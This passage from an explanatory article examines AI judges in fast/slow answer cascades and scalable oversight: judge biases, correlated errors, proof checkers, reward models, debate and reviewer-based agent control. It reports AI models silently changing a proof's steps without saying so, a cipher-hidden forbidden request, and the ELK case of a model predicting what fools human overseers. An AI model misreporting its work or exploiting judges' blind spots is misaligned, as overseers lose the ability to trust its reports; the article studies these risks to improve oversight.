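Removing the bias improves the system in Case 2 but makes it worse in Case 1, where the slow answer is right on 11 of every 12 split questions and favouring it is usually correct. An operator who knows this can build in the preference explicitly, for instance by using the fast answer only when an unbiased judge is very confident in it. That is safer than relying on length, which favours the slow answer just as strongly on questions where deliberation does harm.

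The simplest remedy is to hide the reasoning and show the judge only the final answers. For the bat-and-ball puzzle, it would compare "10 cents" with "5 cents". This makes judging harder, because the judge can't check the steps for errors, but it also prevents persuasive reasoning from influencing the choice. Where the reasoning is needed, as in a legal argument, the software can ask for a summary of each answer in a fixed number of words. The essay study offers some support for fixing the length. The models' comments on the essays were three to eight times as long as the examiners', but when the researchers cut them to the same length, staff and students had difficulty telling which were which.

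Those readers also liked the comments less once they learned that AI had written them. Labels can influence a judge even when the text doesn't change, so the software should also hide which answer is "fast" and which is "expert".

### Sensitivity to order

A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first, or whichever comes second. Researchers measure this bias by presenting each pair in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer will reverse its choice on every pair when the order is swapped.

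In experiments by Song and colleagues, models compared pairs of their own answers and preferred the first with an average probability of 0.56, compared with 0.50 for an unbiased judge. The researchers did not consider this a serious problem. But the standard deviation was 0.12, so some models or rounds must have been well above the average.

Swapping the order of the answers also works as a safeguard. If the judge picks the same answer both times, the system uses it. If the verdicts conflict, the system can fall back on whichever route is usually better or call a stronger judge. This doubles the computation needed for judging. It doesn't correct length bias or self-preference, because swapping changes neither the length of the answers nor which model wrote them. A judge that always picks the longer answer would still give the same verdict in both orders.

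Scoring each answer separately would avoid the issue of order, but Ashley and colleagues found that their judge distinguished less between models when it graded each response alone than when it saw all the responses together.

### Why a judge from another company may not help

A judge from a different company that wrote none of the answers can't favour its own, but it can still make the same mistakes as the models that wrote them. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked at random among the wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate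 models, even when their companies and architectures were different.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are, adjusting for their accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.81 + 0.01) even if their mistakes are unrelated. If they do so on 94%, their agreement is two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect. (The full measure also accounts for which wrong options the models favour.) The researchers found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for how good those models were. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as capabilities improved. Self-preference may then be the extreme case of a general preference for answers the judge would have given.

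A cascade can accept many more wrong answers if the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the fast model. Suppose a judge answers each four-option question itself, is right 90% of the time, and accepts the fast answer if the two match. If its mistakes were unrelated to the fast model's, it would be wrong on 10% of the questions that the fast model gets wrong, and would match the fast answer on a third of those. It would therefore accept about 3% of the wrong fast answers. Now suppose that hard questions are hard for both models, so the judge is wrong on 40% of the questions that the fast model gets wrong, and that their answers match 60% of the time when both are wrong. The judge would then accept 24% of the wrong fast answers.

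A judge that was right only 80% of the time, but whose mistakes were unrelated to the fast model's, would accept about 7%. It would also reject a fifth of the correct fast answers, so the operator would pay for more slow answers. If the slow answers are good, catching many more of the fast model's mistakes may justify the extra expense.

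## Which judges are reliable, and on what tasks?

Developers can avoid the mistakes that language models share by using a judge that isn't a language model, such as a program that runs code or checks a formal proof. Such judges exist for only a few kinds of question. For the rest, developers have to train a judge.

| Judge | What it checks | How developers make it | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
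| Test suite | Whether code gives the expected output on chosen inputs | People or models write the tests | Writing good tests | Accepts code that fails on untested inputs |
| Proof checker | Whether each step of a formal proof follows | People write a fixed program | Translating questions and answers into formal language | Accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Reward model | Which answer people would prefer | Training on ranked pairs of answers | One pass through a model per answer | Rewards style |
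| Reasoning judge | Whatever its written assessment covers | Training on assessments that ended in the right verdict | Many written tokens per verdict | Picks the right answer for poor reasons |
| Combination of judges | Whether the judges' votes together favour an answer | Estimating how accurate each judge is | One pass per judge per answer | Shared mistakes |
| Decision model | Any question with fixed options | Training for accurate probabilities | One pass, often a fraction of a cent | Questions that need several steps of reasoning |

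### Running the code

A test suite is a reliable judge only if its tests catch wrong programs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a check of 216 repaired programs that had passed their tests but differed from the reference solution, and only 4 of them (1.85%) were wrong. The tests came from programming contests, whose organisers design them to catch wrong solutions.

Tests from ordinary software projects seem to be weaker. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 fix 500 real software bugs. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every test still failed on some other input. The researchers found these failures using formal specifications, which state mathematically what a program must do on every input. The two audits used different methods, so the quality of the tests may not explain the whole difference.

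In one of the bugs, a plotting program cut off part of a histogram because it had calculated the box around the plot from a simplified set of points. The main requirements in the specification for the fix are that every point must lie inside the box and each side of the box must touch a point. Without the second requirement, a program could pass by returning an enormous box.

Opus 4.8 fixed 95.1% of the bugs when it received a correct specification, compared with 85.0% without one. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour.

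Tests have a similar weakness when the model that wrote the code also writes them. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines failed programs for simulating physical structures. GPT-5.6 Sol tested one of its programs only on a cube aligned with the axes. The program passed, then failed on a distorted shape. In 71 of the failed submissions (28.5%), the program and the calculations meant to check it shared an error or an untested assumption. In a dual-output system, a different model could write the tests from the question alone. This would prevent the tests from copying an answer's mistakes, but both models could still misread the question in the same way.

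### Proof checkers and the meaning of a statement

Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. If Lean accepts a proof with no steps left out and no extra assumptions, the formal theorem is true. The proof's length and persuasiveness don't affect the verdict. But most questions arrive in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them first, and Lean doesn't check that the translation matches the question.

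*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A compact set of real numbers is bounded and includes its end points.) Lean accepts three different versions as well-formed statements:

- The faithful version requires the set to contain at least one point. It states that a single point x has a value at least as high as every other point's.
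- The second version leaves out the requirement that the set contain a point. It is false, because an empty set has no highest point.
- The third version reverses the order. For every point y, there is some point x with a value at least as high. This is trivially true, because x can be y itself.

Nobody can prove the second version, so someone would probably notice the mistake. The third has a very short proof, and a judge that checks only whether the proof is valid would approve it. It is therefore safest to have a person check the formal statement before the model tries to prove it by either the fast or the slow route.

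Even when the statement is right, Lean may check a different proof from the one the user reads. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a faulty proof. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked for the proof in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

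Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written paper needs four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and uses a different argument. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that every step in the paper is correct. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper contains an error.

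This kind of silent correction is more common in incorrect steps, which are the ones a judge needs to catch. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts found that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). Often a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean wouldn't accept the translated step with the error in it, so the system corrected the error, although it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning.

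### Reward models

A reward model doesn't need a formal statement, because it learns from people's preferences. The usual training method turns the difference between two answers' scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

The earlier scores of 1.8 for "5 cents" and 0.3 for "10 cents" give a probability of about 82% that people prefer "5 cents". Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences more likely, so the model learns whatever predicts those preferences, including length, tone and layout as well as correctness.

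Reward models take little compute to run, but they can be barely better at picking correct answers than a rule that chooses the most common one. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B generate 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of maths, science and general knowledge. The first answer was right 68.4% of the time, and choosing the most common answer raised this to 72.2%. A reward model that led a standard ranking reached 72.7%, while a perfect judge would have reached 91.9%.

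### Judges that reason before deciding

A judge can also write out an assessment before it chooses. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained one called EvalPlanner, which works in three steps:

1. Read the question and both answers, and write a plan for assessing answers to that question.
2. Carry out the plan on both answers, step by step.
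3. Name the better answer.

In one example, a user asks for the name and type of a restaurant and nothing else. One answer gives only these, and the other adds the location and price. EvalPlanner picks the shorter answer because its plan includes a check for unrequested information. The researchers generated the first training plans from the question alone, so that each plan would describe how to assess an answer without assessing one. But the trained judge has both answers in its input when it writes the plan, so it could still choose criteria that suit an answer it already favours.

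Training a judge requires pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. For maths questions, Saha and colleagues used an answer key. For other requests, they had a model respond to a slightly altered version of the request and used that response as the worse answer to the original. The judge wrote five evaluation plans for each question and carried out each one eight times, four times with the answers in each order. Saha and colleagues then trained the judge to favour the attempts that reached the right verdict.

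Training on about 22,000 such pairs raised accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used test of judges, from 84.0% to 93.9%. In a smaller experiment, a judge trained to give only a verdict scored 86.2%, and one trained to imitate successful assessments scored 86.8%. Further training to prefer successful assessments over unsuccessful ones raised the second judge's score to 90.5%. Writing out the reasoning therefore helped little until the judge had also learned from unsuccessful assessments.

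EvalPlanner did much worse on JudgeBench, which consists of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. Its better version was right on 56.6% of the pairs, compared with 48.6% before training. A judge gets credit only if it picks the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25% instead of 50%. Even so, a judge with this accuracy is a weak basis for choosing between a fast and a slow answer, which are most likely to differ on hard questions.

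### The right answer for the wrong reasons

Training that rewards only the verdict can make a judge's reasons worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models' reasons with those of human experts. In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred response B because response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, though they noted that B left out the idea of playing "in advance".

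OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, but o3 gave three of the experts' four points and o3-mini gave none. Instead, o3-mini praised B's emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length. A judge like this will do well as long as the better answer also looks better. In a dual-output system, the slow answer usually looks more careful, so such a judge would make mistakes on questions where only the fast answer is right.

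Wang and colleagues then trained two versions of a judge. One earned a reward for the right verdict. The other's reward was:

reward = match with the experts' reasons × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

Before training, the judge gave about 25% of the experts' reasons. This fell to 21% in the version trained on verdicts alone and rose to 37% in the version rewarded for its reasons. Training on verdicts alone also increased the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other, from 18% to 62%. Rewarding the reasons nearly eliminated such reasons and raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 75.7% to 82.0%.

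Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of how good a judge's reasons are. A judge gets no credit for finding a real fault the experts missed, and the reasons it writes may not be the ones that determined its verdict. The higher accuracy on JudgeBench is better evidence because it doesn't depend on whether the judge's reasons match an expert's. The method also needs people to write down their reasons, which makes the training data more expensive.

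### Checking the criticisms

A judge of mathematical proofs can give the right score for an invented reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the faults in a written proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had scored the training proofs on the same scale, and the verifier's reward was:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − mathematician's score|

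If the correct score was 0.5, the verifier could earn the full reward by giving 0.5 and inventing a fault. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented fault could reduce the reward to 0. The average quality rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The quality ratings came from the meta-verifier itself, so they may overstate the improvement.

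The model that writes the proofs also had to learn to assess them, because it initially tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find faults. In training, 76% of its reward came from the proof's score and 24% from an accurate, well-founded self-assessment. A worthless proof can therefore earn 0.24 out of a possible 1 if the model rates it as worthless, but nothing if the model rates it as perfect.

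For hard problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then rewrites the best proofs in response to the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds, and stops early if a proof passes all 64 checks. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, mathematicians gave its proofs 118 points out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human score.

Repeated checks can make up for a verifier that often misses faults. If it misses a particular fault 90% of the time and the checks are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is about 0.1%. But if the verifier can't detect the fault at all, the proof will pass no matter how many times the verifier checks it. False alarms also add up. If each check has a 1% chance of reporting a nonexistent fault in a perfect proof, the proof will pass all 64 only 53% of the time, which is one reason the meta-verifier matters.

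This verifier checks the same proof the user reads, so it avoids Lean's translation problem but lacks Lean's guarantee. It uses far too much computation for most cascades and is better suited to parallel selection on problems where a correct proof justifies thousands of checks.

### Combining weak verifiers

An operator who has several mediocre judges could average their scores, but this can do more harm than good. In the experiment with 100 answers per question, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that averaging ten highly ranked reward models gave 69.1% accuracy, which is worse than the 72.7% from one of them alone. Their own method, Weaver, reached 87.7% with 33 reward models and language-model judges. It gives more weight to the accurate ones:

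1. Turn every judge's score into a vote for or against the answer.
2. Discard judges whose votes carry little information.
3. Estimate how often each remaining judge accepts right answers and wrong ones.
4. Use these rates to calculate the probability that the answer is right, and pick the answer with the highest probability.

Suppose half of the answers are right. Judge A accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, while B and C each accept 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If A rejects an answer and B and C accept it, a majority vote would approve it. By the calculation in step 4, the probability of these votes is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for a right answer and 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2 for a wrong one. The probability that the answer is right is therefore 0.036/0.236, or about 15%.

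Step 3 is difficult without an answer key. Weaver uses the correct answers to about 1% of the questions to estimate q, the share of answers that are right. It then looks at how often the judges agree. If t₁ and t₂ are the rates at which two judges accept right answers, and f₁ and f₂ the rates at which they accept wrong ones, then:

share of answers that both accept = q t₁t₂ + (1 − q) f₁f₂

Every pair of judges gives an equation like this, and Weaver searches for the rates that best fit all the equations. Each equation assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent. If two judges tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement can lead the method to overestimate their accuracy. Shared mistakes on hard questions also explain why each additional judge helped less than the one before.

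With 100 answers and 33 judges, Weaver can need 3,300 assessments per question. To reduce this, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model, with 400 million parameters, to predict Weaver's combined score. The small model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut computation by at least 97%, although they trained and tested it on questions from the same benchmarks. A dual-output system has only two answers to assess, so Weaver would need less computation there but would have fewer chances to find a right answer.

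### Judging arguments that have no answer key

In philosophy or long-term strategy, there may be no correct answer to compare with, and experts can only rate how good an argument is. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to train a judge on such ratings. The judge reads an argument and a critique of it, then rates the critique with a digit from 0 to 9. The final rating is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. If it gives 6 and 8 a probability of 50% each, the final rating is 7.

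The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B on a few hundred expert ratings, with partial credit for digits close to the expert's. Training closed about half of the gap between Qwen and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, measured by how badly each judge misordered critiques compared with the expert. Most of the gain came from recognising bad critiques. On one set of test questions, the untrained model gave a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the worst critiques written by models and 10% of the worst written by people. The trained model gave none of them such a high score.

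To test whether the trained judge had merely learned to distrust the way models write, the researchers had the critiques reworded. The judge kept its advantage, so it can't have relied only on the original wording. When they translated the critiques into Mandarin, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one in two of five runs, possibly because it hadn't been trained enough. In one run that they extended from three passes through the data to twelve, the error fell from 0.076 to 0.053 in English and from 0.084 to 0.055 in Mandarin.

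A superficial feature that survives rewording and translation, such as the structure of a critique, could still influence the judge. It is also unclear how reliable the judge would remain if another model were trained to get high scores from it. The researchers expect such training to favor outputs that exploit the judge's weaknesses, as it might with any learned reward.

### Decision models and calibrated probabilities

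The conceptual judge gives its rating in a single pass, without writing any reasoning. Decision models answer many kinds of question this way. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), TypeSafe released its decision model, Jev, in early access on September 15, 2026. A developer supplies text and asks Jev to choose from a list of options, rate the text on a scale or estimate the probability that a statement is true. A cascade could send Jev the question and the fast answer and ask for the probability that the answer is correct.

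Jev is trained to be calibrated, which helps an operator choose a threshold. If the best rule is to accept any fast answer at least 85% likely to be right, as in the earlier example, the operator can set the threshold at 85%. If the accepted answers have an average probability of 94%, about 6% of them will be wrong. With a poorly calibrated judge, the operator would have to find the threshold and the error rate by testing the judge on many questions with known answers.

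Calibration alone doesn't make a judge reliable. If 70% of fast answers are right, a judge that gives every fast answer a 70% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

System1-Arena, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, compares 30 models on both qualities. It contains 92,125 questions, and the table uses the 78,362 that don't involve acting as an agent. The judging column covers tasks in which a model assesses language model output. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the correct ones, so lower is better. With two options, a model scores 0.08 if it gives the right one a probability of 80%, and 1.28 if it gives it 20%.

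| Model | Accuracy overall | Accuracy on judging | Brier score | Typical delay | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.1% | 77.8% | 0.232 | 2.3 s | $10.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.1% | 77.0% | 0.282 | 2.2 s | $15.05 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.4% | 74.8% | 0.340 | 1.4 s | $2.83 |
| Jev 1.13 | 72.6% | 68.4% | 0.349 | 0.3 s | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 71.2% | 67.1% | 0.461 | 1.3 s | $0.14 |
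| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 70.9% | 68.5% | 0.369 | 0.3 s | $0.04 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is the most accurate, but it costs about 70 times as much as GPT-6 Luna and 200 times as much as Jev. All six models score lower on judging than they do overall. In the earlier calculation, parallel selection required a judge that was right on 60% of split questions in one case and 91.7% in the other. If these judging scores carried over to split questions, all six models would meet the first threshold and none would meet the second. The scores may not carry over, because the benchmark's tasks differ from an operator's own questions.

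For a cascade, cost may matter more than the nine-point accuracy gap between Jev and Opus. If Opus also produces the slow answer, using it as the judge could cost nearly as much as sending every question to the slow route, whereas using Jev would add almost nothing.

The most accurate judge also isn't always the best for setting thresholds. The open-weight model Gemma-4-31B was slightly more accurate than Jev, at 73.9%, but its Brier score was 0.474. It gave its chosen option a probability of at least 99.9% on 87% of questions, so few thresholds would separate its good answers from its bad ones. Reasoning can make overconfidence worse. Letting Qwen3.8-27B use up to 2,048 tokens to think raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 75.6%, but raised its average confidence from 81.4% to 97.4%.

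Decision models also lose some reliability by answering quickly. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that false statements misled fast judges more easily than they misled the same base model when it could reason briefly.

A decision model may be more dependable when the question is about something visible in the text. In *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026), Jev monitored slow reasoning as a model wrote it. After about every 256 tokens, Jev estimated the probability that the model had reached an answer and was rechecking it without naming a specific concern. It didn't assess whether the answer was right. If this rechecking seemed likely, the software inserted a reminder, and if the behaviour continued, it ended the reasoning and asked for the answer. This shortened the reasoning by 36% in one model and 16% in another, with almost no change in average accuracy.

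The same system can also improve the answers. On questions with missing or contradictory information, Jev looked for signs that the model had noticed the problem but was still trying to give a definite answer. With this check, the model correctly declined to answer 87.2% of these questions, up from 70.5%. The check can't catch mistakes when the model hasn't written down any doubts.

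## What does the design offer as a method of oversight?

Overseeing an AI system means checking its work and correcting the system when something goes wrong. This gets harder as systems take on work that their overseers couldn't do themselves. Researchers call methods meant to keep working in that situation scalable oversight. In a dual-output system that uses parallel selection, the judge is a natural place for such checks because no answer reaches the user unless the judge picks it. An operator who installed the judge to catch mistakes could also use it to stop harmful or dishonest answers.

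### The case for a separate judge

When the two answers differ, the operator knows the question deserves a closer look. In Case 1 of the earlier calculation, the slow answer is right on 90% of questions, exactly one answer is right on 24%, and both are wrong on 8%. Suppose that when both are wrong, they differ half the time, and that a person who always finds the right answer reviews every disagreement. That person sees 28% of the questions, and accuracy rises to 96%. On the remaining 4%, both routes give the same wrong answer, so the person doesn't review it.

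Comparing the two answers works best for catching accidental mistakes. A model trying to mislead its users could do so in both answers, so agreement between them is not evidence of honesty.

The operator can also change the judge without retraining the model that writes the answers. If a company finds that its system gives out customers' addresses, it can add a rule to the judge's instructions the same day, and remove the rule if it blocks too much. Retraining the answering model takes longer and may change its other behaviour too.

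Deliberation lets a system apply written principles before it answers. OpenAI relied on this in deliberative alignment, a training method it announced in December 2024. It collected responses in which a model reasoned about the relevant safety rules, then trained the model on them with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learned to recall the rules. In a second stage, another model scored how well each response followed the rules, and training reinforced high-scoring responses. In one example, a user hides a forbidden request in a cipher. A model that reasons first can decode the request and refuse it, which a model that answers at once may fail to do.

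System 2 alignment is a proposal to extend such checks to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions. One form of it works like this:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as sending an email, or a change to its own goals or memory.
2. The software estimates how much harm a mistake could do.
3. If the stakes are high, a fresh copy of the model reviews the proposal against written principles, without most of the conversation that led to it.
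4. The software carries out the proposal, sends it back or asks a person.

Having a reviewer check an agent's proposals resembles a cascade, with the proposal as the fast answer and the reviewer as the judge. The reviewer checks changes in belief as well as actions. For example, an agent with the goal of helping people might conclude that "person" means any being that can feel. This would change the meaning of its goal, but nothing it did that day would look wrong, so a review of actions alone might miss the change.

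Part of the argument for System 2 alignment is that adding safety principles to an existing review should cost little. Developers need some kind of review anyway, to stop agents from wasting customers' money or embarrassing the company.

The proposal assumes that the reviewer understands the principles as they were intended and that the software recognises which of the agent's proposals are important. It helps if the agent's written reasoning reflects what drives its choices, but even if it doesn't, the reviewer can still assess an action's likely consequences. The reviewer must also be free of the fault it is looking for. A fresh copy has the advantage of not having followed the train of thought that led the agent astray, but it has the same weights, so a bad goal that came from training will be present in both. Even people who favour the approach consider it an open question whether such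 reviews would control a system far more capable than its developers.

### Honest answers and honest judgments

The main objection to using a judge is that developers who don't know how to train a model to answer honestly may not know how to train one to judge honestly either.

An example from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows what can go wrong. A model predicts what will happen to a diamond on a pedestal, and people can see only a picture of the scene. Suppose the model predicts that the diamond will disappear but that the picture will look unchanged. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, a "direct translator" reports what the model predicts and answers no, while a "human simulator" works out what a person looking at the picture would say and answers yes.

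Both kinds of model give the same answers whenever people can see the truth, so training on those cases can't favour one over the other. If the training data also includes cases in which people were fooled, the simulator fits it better, and training penalises the honest answer.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post that grew out of work with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, examines why training might produce the simulator. An honest model needs a way to translate everything it has worked out into ordinary language, while a simulator only has to use the model of people it already contains to predict what they would say. If training favours simpler solutions, it may favour the simulator.

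Christiano proposed a way to remove this advantage. The model would have two outputs, one honest and one that predicts the human answer, and the two would have to agree on questions that people answer reliably. The model could then work out how people use words partly from what the words mean. Suppose the honest translation takes 10,000 bits to specify and the lookup takes 1,000. Together they need 11,000 bits, but if the agreement saves 10,000 bits in describing how people use language, the net total is 1,000, the same as for the lookup alone.

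The post then considers ways around the requirement. One version of the proposal requires agreement only on questions that people can understand. A model could satisfy this by representing people as understanding nothing, but then the saving that was supposed to offset the demands of honesty would disappear. The post calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and considers it basically fatal to that version.

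In the forum discussion of these ideas, a critic also objected that even a perfectly honest model has to decide which true things to say. There is one right answer to how many chairs are in a room, but there are many honest answers to how someone should design a chair, and choosing a good one depends on what the person values. The reply was that developers could train the model only to avoid answers that are much worse than others. For open questions, two models could debate which answer is better, with the honest model supplying the facts. The critic answered that this replaces one problem with another of the same kind, because developers might get a judge that predicts human judgments instead of a model that predicts human answers.

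A comment on *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* gives a more cautious form of the reply. Training would teach a model to recognise when one answer is unambiguously worse than another, and would penalise an answer only in such cases. This avoids penalising an honest answer for its wording, but it doesn't help when people are confidently wrong. The commenter also acknowledges that the idea still has many problems.

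The objection applies to a dual-output system whose slow answer comes from a model more expert than the judge. The slow answer to a programming question might contain a security hole that only the expert model would detect. If people prefer that answer to the fast one because it is tidier, a judge trained on their choices learns the same preference.

Suppose a judge picks correctly on 95% of the split questions it can check, and otherwise picks the more convincing answer.

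| Split questions the judge can check | How often the more convincing answer is right on the rest | Judge's accuracy on split questions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 86% |
| 20% | 50% | 59% |
| 20% | 20% | 35% |

The second row represents a more capable pair of answerers with the same judge. In the third row, the wrong answers are also more convincing than the right ones, which could happen if training rewarded persuasion, and the judge would do worse than a coin toss.

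The objection is strongest for questions that no one can check. When a judge can run a program or verify a formal proof, it doesn't have to predict anyone's opinion. Many questions lie between these extremes, and for those the strength of the objection depends partly on whether someone can break a hard judgment into parts that a weaker judge can check.

### Letting the answerers argue

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate as a method of oversight, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Unlike the judge in parallel selection, the judge in a debate also reads the case against each answer. On the bat-and-ball puzzle, the debater defending "5 cents" can point out that a 10-cent ball makes the total too high, which the judge can check without solving the puzzle. Debate works if exposing a false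 claim is easier than defending one.

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and may take questions from the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges did worse with a consultant than with a debate if the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. That condition makes consultancy look worse than it would in practice, because a real assistant usually argues for the answer it considers right.

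In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three turns each, with a limit of 100 words per turn. The judges chose a statement before reading and again afterwards.

| Judge and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
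|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped people, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The two groups of people also started from different levels. Their final scores differ by about nine points, which could be due to chance with 507 participants spread over five experiments. When the final question was about a related topic instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the rise was not statistically significant. Results for AI judges varied by model, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 may also be due to chance.

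Carro and colleagues also tested groups of judges. Weighted voting raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no voting or discussion method reliably improved the AI judges' results. In groups of similar AI judges, minorities gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one, while in diverse groups the pattern reversed. This is another reason to combine different kinds of judges, and a reason to have them vote separately.

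Debate also seems to help some AI judges on tasks with checkable answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and abstract puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a critic that was free to agree or disagree responded. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The baseline had no critic, but the proposer still defended its own solution instead of one the researchers had assigned. The last column below shows macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

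| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |

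In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to read. These differences may explain which pairs improved, but with only five pairs, this is still a hypothesis. The size of the gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain it, because the first pair improved and the second didn't, even though the first has a smaller gap.

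In the successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often it rejected right ones. These false acceptances are the most damaging errors in a cascade. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, because most of the benefit came from the critic's first response. A cascade could copy this by having a stronger model write one short criticism of a fast answer before the judge decides whether to accept it. The operator would have to make sure that this costs less than asking the stronger model for the slow answer.

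A judge that reaches the right verdict after a debate may still have believed a false criticism. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is meant to help researchers detect this. It contains five sets of problems, with expert notes on what is wrong in each flawed solution. Some items are arguments that correctly label a program as right or wrong but misidentify the errors. If debaters won more often with invented flaws as questions got harder, researchers who checked only the verdicts might not notice until accuracy collapsed.

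### When the overseer defers

Some apparent successes of oversight may involve very little checking. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone, and suggested that the participants had questioned the model skilfully. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and proposed a simpler explanation, that people answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

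This strategy can beat both partners without anyone examining an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of four-option questions and guesses the others, which gives 47.5%. The model is right on 70%, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79%

The person catches the model's mistakes only on questions they could already answer, so they catch none once the model works entirely on questions they can't answer.

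On a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when the person sent no messages. This fits the simpler explanation but doesn't prove it, because hard questions may also lead to longer conversations. On a second task, about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, the length of the conversation made no difference to accuracy. Participants could seldom have known those answers in advance, so the strategy would have been of little use.

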